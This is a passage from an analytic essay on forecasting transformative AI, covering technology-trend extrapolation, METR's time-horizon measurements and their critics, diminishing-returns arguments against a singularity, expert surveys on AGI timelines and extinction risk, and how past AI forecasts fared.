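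Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each based on six years of data. The errors grew much as the formula predicted, although good and bad years tended to come in runs, which made the errors larger than independent shocks would have. Over the longest periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes the opposite error in a comparison of six energy technologies, where every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

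These results are encouraging for extending trends, but the sample makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the whole record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stall.

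Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well in Nagy and colleagues' comparison, where production usually grew exponentially. When it does, the two laws predict nearly the same costs. Their predictions differ when production stops growing at its old rate, because progress continues at the same pace only under Moore's law. AI developers have been increasing their spending and computing power very fast, so a graph of AI progress over time can't show which law applies. Suppose an ability doubles every 3.6 months because the effort behind it doubles every six. If the effort then takes a year to double, the ability will take 7.2 months to double, even without a new technical obstacle.

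### Sudden jumps

Trends can also fail when progress jumps suddenly. In a study published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for events that brought, all at once, more progress than the earlier rate would have produced in a century. It found ten clear cases, and about a third of the trends contained at least one. The researchers had chosen trends in which they suspected jumps, so a third is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

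The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten. They released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that reaching the same level on the old trend would have taken thousands of years. But whether a technology shows a jump can depend on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were enormously expensive.

The study shows that sudden jumps happen, but too rarely for proponents to expect a sudden transformation by default. It also offers sceptics little reassurance, since no one extending the record of chemical explosives would have predicted the atomic bomb.

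### Exponentials and S-curves

Kurzweil expects progress as a whole to stay exponential, while Modis expects it to level off. Both ways of extending the trend have produced some wrong predictions.

The historian Henry Adams was an early believer in exponential progress. Fisher and Severini describe how in 1904 he took the doubling of coal extraction as a sign of a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth in coal extraction was real, but it could not support a forecast about thought. Kurzweil's theory is harder to disprove than Adams's, since he can interpret a slowdown in any one technology as the moment before its successor takes over. That also makes the theory less informative about the next twenty years.

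Modis made the opposite mistake. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis presented the figure as a rough illustration, but he set the ceiling too low even in an unusually easy case, since the share of people who use something can't exceed 100 per cent.

The mathematics of an S-curve explains why this is so difficult. In the standard version, called logistic growth, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

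$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

where *r* is the rate at which it would grow if there were no ceiling. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.95, so the S-curve is growing only 5 per cent more slowly than an exponential.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with an exponential | Doublings left below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
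| 5% | 95% | 4.3 |
| 14% | 86% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

Measurements of AI progress are rarely accurate enough to detect a slowdown of 5 per cent. If the smallest detectable slowdown is about 14 per cent, progress will be fewer than three doublings from its ceiling by the time anyone notices. A sceptic can therefore be right that AI progress will level off before there is any evidence of it. But the same data are compatible with a ceiling a thousand times higher, so knowing that every exponential ends is not enough to predict when this one will.

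### How METR measures time horizons

METR's is now the most debated AI trend. Individual tests of AI are hard to extrapolate because models often reach the top score within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. METR wanted a scale that would last longer and have meaningful units, so it chose the time people need to complete a task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program. A typical one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. A computer can score every task. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than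 800 attempts. For most tasks, METR defined the length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of the other 21 tasks.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. To find a model's time horizon *h*, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

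$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The number *β* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and the company's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues also measured horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, which were about five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace.

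Progress since then has clearly been faster than the old trend predicted, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by then, and METR's report of that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and that less than two months later METR estimated 12 hours for a new model. She doesn't take that estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

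The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That slowdown has not happened so far. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, the same pace the post calculated from an earlier METR update. The prediction could still come true in 2027, and it deserves more attention than a general remark about S-curves because it is based on a specific cause.

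### From 27 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues counted a working month as 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a factor of 6.2, and the number of doublings it requires is

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{27} \approx 2.63$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. Even at the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about eighteen months, until mid-2028. That is the early end of the range Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025, which ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

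A 50 per cent time horizon of one month means that AI succeeds at month-long tasks only half the time. Anyone who needs better odds will want the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If that horizon is still five times shorter when the 50 per cent horizon reaches a month, it will need another 2.3 doublings to reach a month too.

| Success rate | Time to reach one working month, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
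|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 80% | 18 months | 35 months |

The table also shows why errors in the starting point affect the forecast less than errors in the growth rate. If the current horizon is overstated by a factor of five, the result comes about eight months later than forecast at the faster pace. If growth stops, however, the horizon may never reach one month. On an S-curve, 27 hours could be 5 per cent of a ceiling of 540 hours (a little over three working months) or a tiny fraction of a much higher ceiling.

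Extrapolating nine months ahead is modest compared with the twenty years that Farmer and Lafond tested, but extrapolating to 2040 is not. Fourteen years at 3.6 months per doubling would give about 47 doublings and a horizon of hundreds of billions of years, which is an implausible length for a piece of work. Long before then, either growth would slow down or the measure would stop being meaningful.

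### What the time horizon leaves out

Some critics doubt the measurements themselves. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using, because the best models had solved so many of them. In an earlier note, METR (2026) disclosed that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks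 to stronger people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

A larger worry is that the tasks are unlike most work, because they come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a project's history. METR agrees, and compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

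METR replies that the trend may be sound even if the level is not. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different time horizons. This is a good answer for moderately messy tasks, but it can't settle the question for work too messy for METR to turn into an automatically scored test.

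Automatic scoring may also exaggerate the speed of progress. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mostly in those two fields. In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no long series of measurements on such tasks to extrapolate from.

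Ramez Naam, a technology writer, checks the trend more directly with data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. This is the more damaging claim, because a delay alone would not explain a widening gap.

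The same company's figures look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of tasks twice as long rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Agents seem to be improving quickly at long tasks they used to fail, while remaining unreliable at short ones. Researchers may also have given them harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

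The last objection, made in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR itself rejects this reading, explaining that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over years, and goals that no program can score. METR's scale is meant for work in which each step depends on what the worker learned from the previous one, so a thousand one-hour problems that a thousand people could do separately don't make a thousand-hour task.

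### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The singularity requires progress to keep speeding up, so a trend that merely continues would not produce it. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that such accelerating growth is unlikely to last. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Computer hardware eventually reaches physical limits. In many fields, huge increases in computing power have produced only steady improvements in performance.

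He criticises an argument that another philosopher, David Chalmers, set out in 2010. If people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build one more intelligent still, and so on. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in intelligence brings a similar gain in the ability to design the next machine. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

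Thorstad's main evidence that gains shrink is Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity. They found that keeping Moore's law going in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini note that research has also become less productive in agriculture and cancer medicine.

Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate throughout this period, though, because the industry kept adding researchers. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about twenty doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling of its ability added more than 15 per cent to the total research effort, progress would speed up despite diminishing returns. The chip industry's experience may not carry over to AI, and researchers also need computing power for experiments, which better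 software cannot supply without limit. But given this calculation, Thorstad needs to show that research productivity falls faster than AI can make up for it, not just that it falls.

Time horizons have been doubling faster since he wrote, which is evidence against the view that steep diminishing returns have already set in. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because diminishing returns concern progress per unit of effort, and developers' effort has also grown enormously.

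The most relevant evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), they estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, they saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

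Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that publication could help other developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to Thorstad's argument. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who finds the situation alarming, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

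Even if METR is right, a single doubling of research speed is compatible with Thorstad's view, because gains that halve each time can also start large. The faster research would contradict him only if it produced AI that sped up research by at least as much again, and this kept happening. The evidence from Anthropic should make people less confident that self-improvement will fade early, but it covers only about one year, so it is little help in judging whether self-improvement can continue through many rounds.

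Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, his argument may not give much support to sceptics of transformative AI. The industrial revolution did not require anything to improve at an ever-increasing rate, and a few more years of growth at the present pace might be enough for AI to have a comparable effect.

### Whether a continuing trend would transform society

A trend can continue for decades before it has large effects, as happened with solar power. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecast that the price would keep falling would have been right, yet in 2013 solar panels still produced less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Their share rose to about 7 per cent by 2024, largely because solar had become cheap enough to compete with coal and gas. To predict when solar would be widely used,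 a forecaster needed to know the price at which buyers would switch as well as the trend in price.

For AI, nobody knows the corresponding threshold. A horizon of one working month might let companies automate most software projects, or they might still need an ability that METR's tasks don't measure, such as choosing which project is worth doing. Slow reorganisation delayed the benefits of electric motors, and it could delay those of AI too. But even if progress stopped tomorrow, society could still change a great deal over the following decades as people found uses for existing systems.

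It therefore helps to estimate the two things separately. Let *C* be the claim that present trends continue for another five years, and *T* the claim that AI transforms society by 2040. Then

$$P(T) = P(C)\,P(T \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(T \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose that a proponent and a sceptic both give *C* a probability of 70 per cent. The proponent thinks that transformation has a 60 per cent chance if the trends continue and a 15 per cent chance if they don't, which comes to about 47 per cent overall. The sceptic's figures are 10 and 2 per cent, which come to about 8 per cent overall. They could agree about every point on METR's graph, including future ones. They disagree about what a machine that can do a month of programming would change, so another doubling of the time horizon will not resolve their disagreement.

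## Forecasters' estimates and how earlier ones turned out

Nobody has measured how capable AI must become before it transforms society, but people who study AI can still estimate the chances. Their estimates can in principle draw on base rates, trends and everything else they know. Researchers have collected thousands of these estimates, which differ enormously. How much weight they deserve depends on how the researchers obtained them and how accurate similar earlier forecasts were.

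### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of its kind, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116.

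These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could take over every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but Grace and colleagues asked only whether machines could do the jobs. The earlier questions in the survey may explain more of the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind.

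AI Impacts, which ran this survey, has carried out four surveys. The latest dates from December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026. Its results are given here as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 2016 figures come from the review of earlier surveys in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee.

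| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines are better at every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for AI to do every task moved 19 years closer in eight years, so researchers have not simply kept repeating that human-level AI is a few decades away. But repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier answers were poor, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should do so at once. The date for every occupation has swung more widely, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. This is partly because such distant medians are very sensitive to changes in opinion. If the combined probability rises by only a quarter of a percentage point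 a year around 50%, a 12-point change in that probability moves the median by 48 years.

Survey results also depend on the analysts' choices, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. The analysts fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. If five people put the chance by 2050 at 0, 10, 30, 80 and 90 per cent, the mean is 42 per cent but the median is 30. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

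Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. The response rate for the 2023 survey was 15 per cent, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people who were unconcerned about AI had been less likely to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. The survey's estimates of dates may be biased in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used to find people.

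Other surveys show that estimates depend on who is asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median date of 2040 to 2050, earlier than AI Impacts found in 2016, but more than 40 per cent of its 170 respondents came from groups devoted to AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 164 people at AI conferences in 2018, and those at a conference on human-level AI expected rapid automation sooner than the rest.

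Researchers disagree even more about catastrophe. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He doubts that outsiders can learn much from a field so divided. In another study that Portfolio cites, only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. These findings are compatible, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

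The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists in AI risk judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe without further precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

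### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament that gave people four months to develop their forecasts, whereas survey respondents may form their opinions in a few minutes. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Institute, the 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on the risks in question. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments. The Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Because it could not reward anyone after human extinction, it scored some long-range answers by how well participants predicted others' forecasts.

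The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. Few people changed their minds during months of argument with money at stake, and the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

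Either the superforecasters or the experts could be the better guide. Superforecasters earn the title in tournaments on world events, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay unusually accurate for several years. But most tournament questions resolve within months, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so the experts' concern is partly a result of who chose to enter the field.

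The Institute later tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. The groups' views were much closer over the next thousand years, when both thought very bad outcomes from AI were quite possible. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how fast AI will change the world.

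Very small probabilities are also hard to express. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5 per cent. When the researchers asked for odds instead, and listed rare events such as death by lightning for comparison, the median fell below one in a million. The experts and superforecasters were more used to probabilities, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.38 per cent and, say, 0.1 per cent.

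### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car has. Experts gave roughly a one in three chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution, a level of impact close to the definition of transformative AI.

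Such figures can be misread, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its early reporting. Panellists saw descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. The Institute at first treated their answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But an answer of 25 per cent for rapid progress could mean a one in four chance that everybody will choose it, or near certainty that a quarter of the panel will. Readers pointed this out, and a commenter on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting its report.

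The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in spring 2026 of when AI would surpass 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that such AI will arrive this century, and would be later if they allowed for the chance that it won't.

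Other researchers think AGI is already here. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent said AGI existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Cybernews used a less demanding definition, a system that matches a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. But over half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, so they evidently disagreed about what present systems can do as well as about the definition. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive will be difficult to score if experts cannot agree whether it already has.

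### What happened to predictions of human-level AI

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

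That range is near enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time the prediction proves wrong. The pattern is a good reason to distrust a bare statement that AGI is twenty years away, and it raises some doubt about the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median was 18 years away. It is weaker evidence that the new estimates are wrong, because many of the failed predictions came from people with the same reasons for optimism and should not count as dozens of independent failures. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that three groups made about 70 per cent of the predictions in a closely related collection: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

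Karnofsky took his dates for the peak of AI hype, 1956 to 1973, from Muehlhauser's study. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to 1994, give or take ten years.

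People often exaggerate this record when they retell it. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and critics still quote the line. Muehlhauser found that Simon added that people would keep an advantage in some manual work, certain kinds of problem solving and services that involve meeting customers. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as saying he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained so many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald", that he may well have been right. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

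These corrections improve the pioneers' record, but Simon's and Good's dates were still badly wrong. A 1972 survey, taken when the peak of hype was nearly over, shows that their optimism was common but not universal. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later still. About six in ten were therefore too optimistic, since no machine could match an adult's general intelligence by 2022.

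### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed a broader set of forecasts, the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed in 1967. With the help of a panel of judges, he found that fewer than half had arrived by 2000. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, which Albright attributed to long, steady declines in cost that gave forecasters a trend to rely on. This is encouraging for predictions about AI, which also depend on computing.

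Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared many more forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, as were those based on quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. The general record therefore does not justify moving every AGI forecast later, which people sometimes suggest because AI forecasts from the 1960s were too optimistic.

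Old forecasts are hard to evaluate. Few forecasters before the 1980s attached probabilities to their predictions, so a reviewer cannot tell a confident error from a tentative guess. Many predictions are also so vague that the reviewer has to decide what would have counted as success.

Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, avoided both difficulties by asking for probabilities at the start. He and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least on some slow-moving subjects. But AI changes quickly, and there was no way to know beforehand which subjects expertise would help with.

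### Scoring recent forecasts

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score the near-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across several AI tests, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

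Forecasters continued to make the same error into 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and his own forecasts for two of the tests in the table were well above the average.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
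| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

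Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. That can be three times as long as promised, which is a worse overrun than the thesis students had, but a much smaller error than expecting a result 28 years later than it came.

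The errors in the table are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. Everyone who made that compromise was wrong in the same direction. If progress slows in 2027, the same forecasters may all prove too optimistic.

At the start of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, invited people to forecast AI progress that year. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes the participants as junior AI professionals who thought AI might have horrible consequences. Their median date for AI that surpasses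 humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is modest support for that date, since someone who expects such AI in 2045 could have forecast the same scores.

Some recent assessments judge an old forecast only against newer ones. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation AGI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and worked out when developers could afford it. Her median date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the method correctly predicted that greater computing power would drive progress, but that the date was about twenty years too late. That may prove correct, but so far it shows only that informed people, including Cotra, have changed their minds, and they could be wrong.

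Proponents have also missed dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows some of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it counted as settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The five are not a fair sample, because they were chosen for their prominence. Even in a fair sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 1 and 70 per cent. The ledger also counts a near miss as a miss. Amodei's date for AI writing 90 per cent of code passed in 2025, but within about a year even Narayanan, who expects slow change, said that AI wrote most of software engineers' code.

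Among sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored it every New Year since. Many were predictions that something would not happen before a given year. These are often easy to get right, because most technologies do not arrive in most years, but Brooks made his when car companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020, and he was right that they would miss that date.

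Brooks also predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later judged that large language models were it, arriving in 2023. That judgment is generous, since those models are a form of deep learning. His prediction about driverless taxis now looks too pessimistic. He did not expect a service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in part of one major American city. Waymo has offered the public a very similar service in San Francisco since 2024, though Brooks stresses that its cars still get help from remote staff.

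Marcus, another sceptic, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock says that people who warn of disaster have almost always been wrong, but neither gives a list or a count. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

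On this evidence, sceptics were right about many promised products but underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming. The 1960s pioneers were too optimistic, so forecasters can't simply correct for a constant bias in one direction.

### From test scores to transformation and catastrophe

Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities over those 18 months, but they were right that the economy would look much the same, as the last row of Todd's table shows. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that proponents have been right about how fast AI would improve, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. He asks how much longer people must wait for the predicted growth and job losses. But Todd and other proponents had also expected little effect by now, so the lack of disruption is only weak evidence for the sceptics.

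Customers pay only for what they find useful, and AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. But $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world's output, and revenue could grow tenfold without the economy looking unusual.

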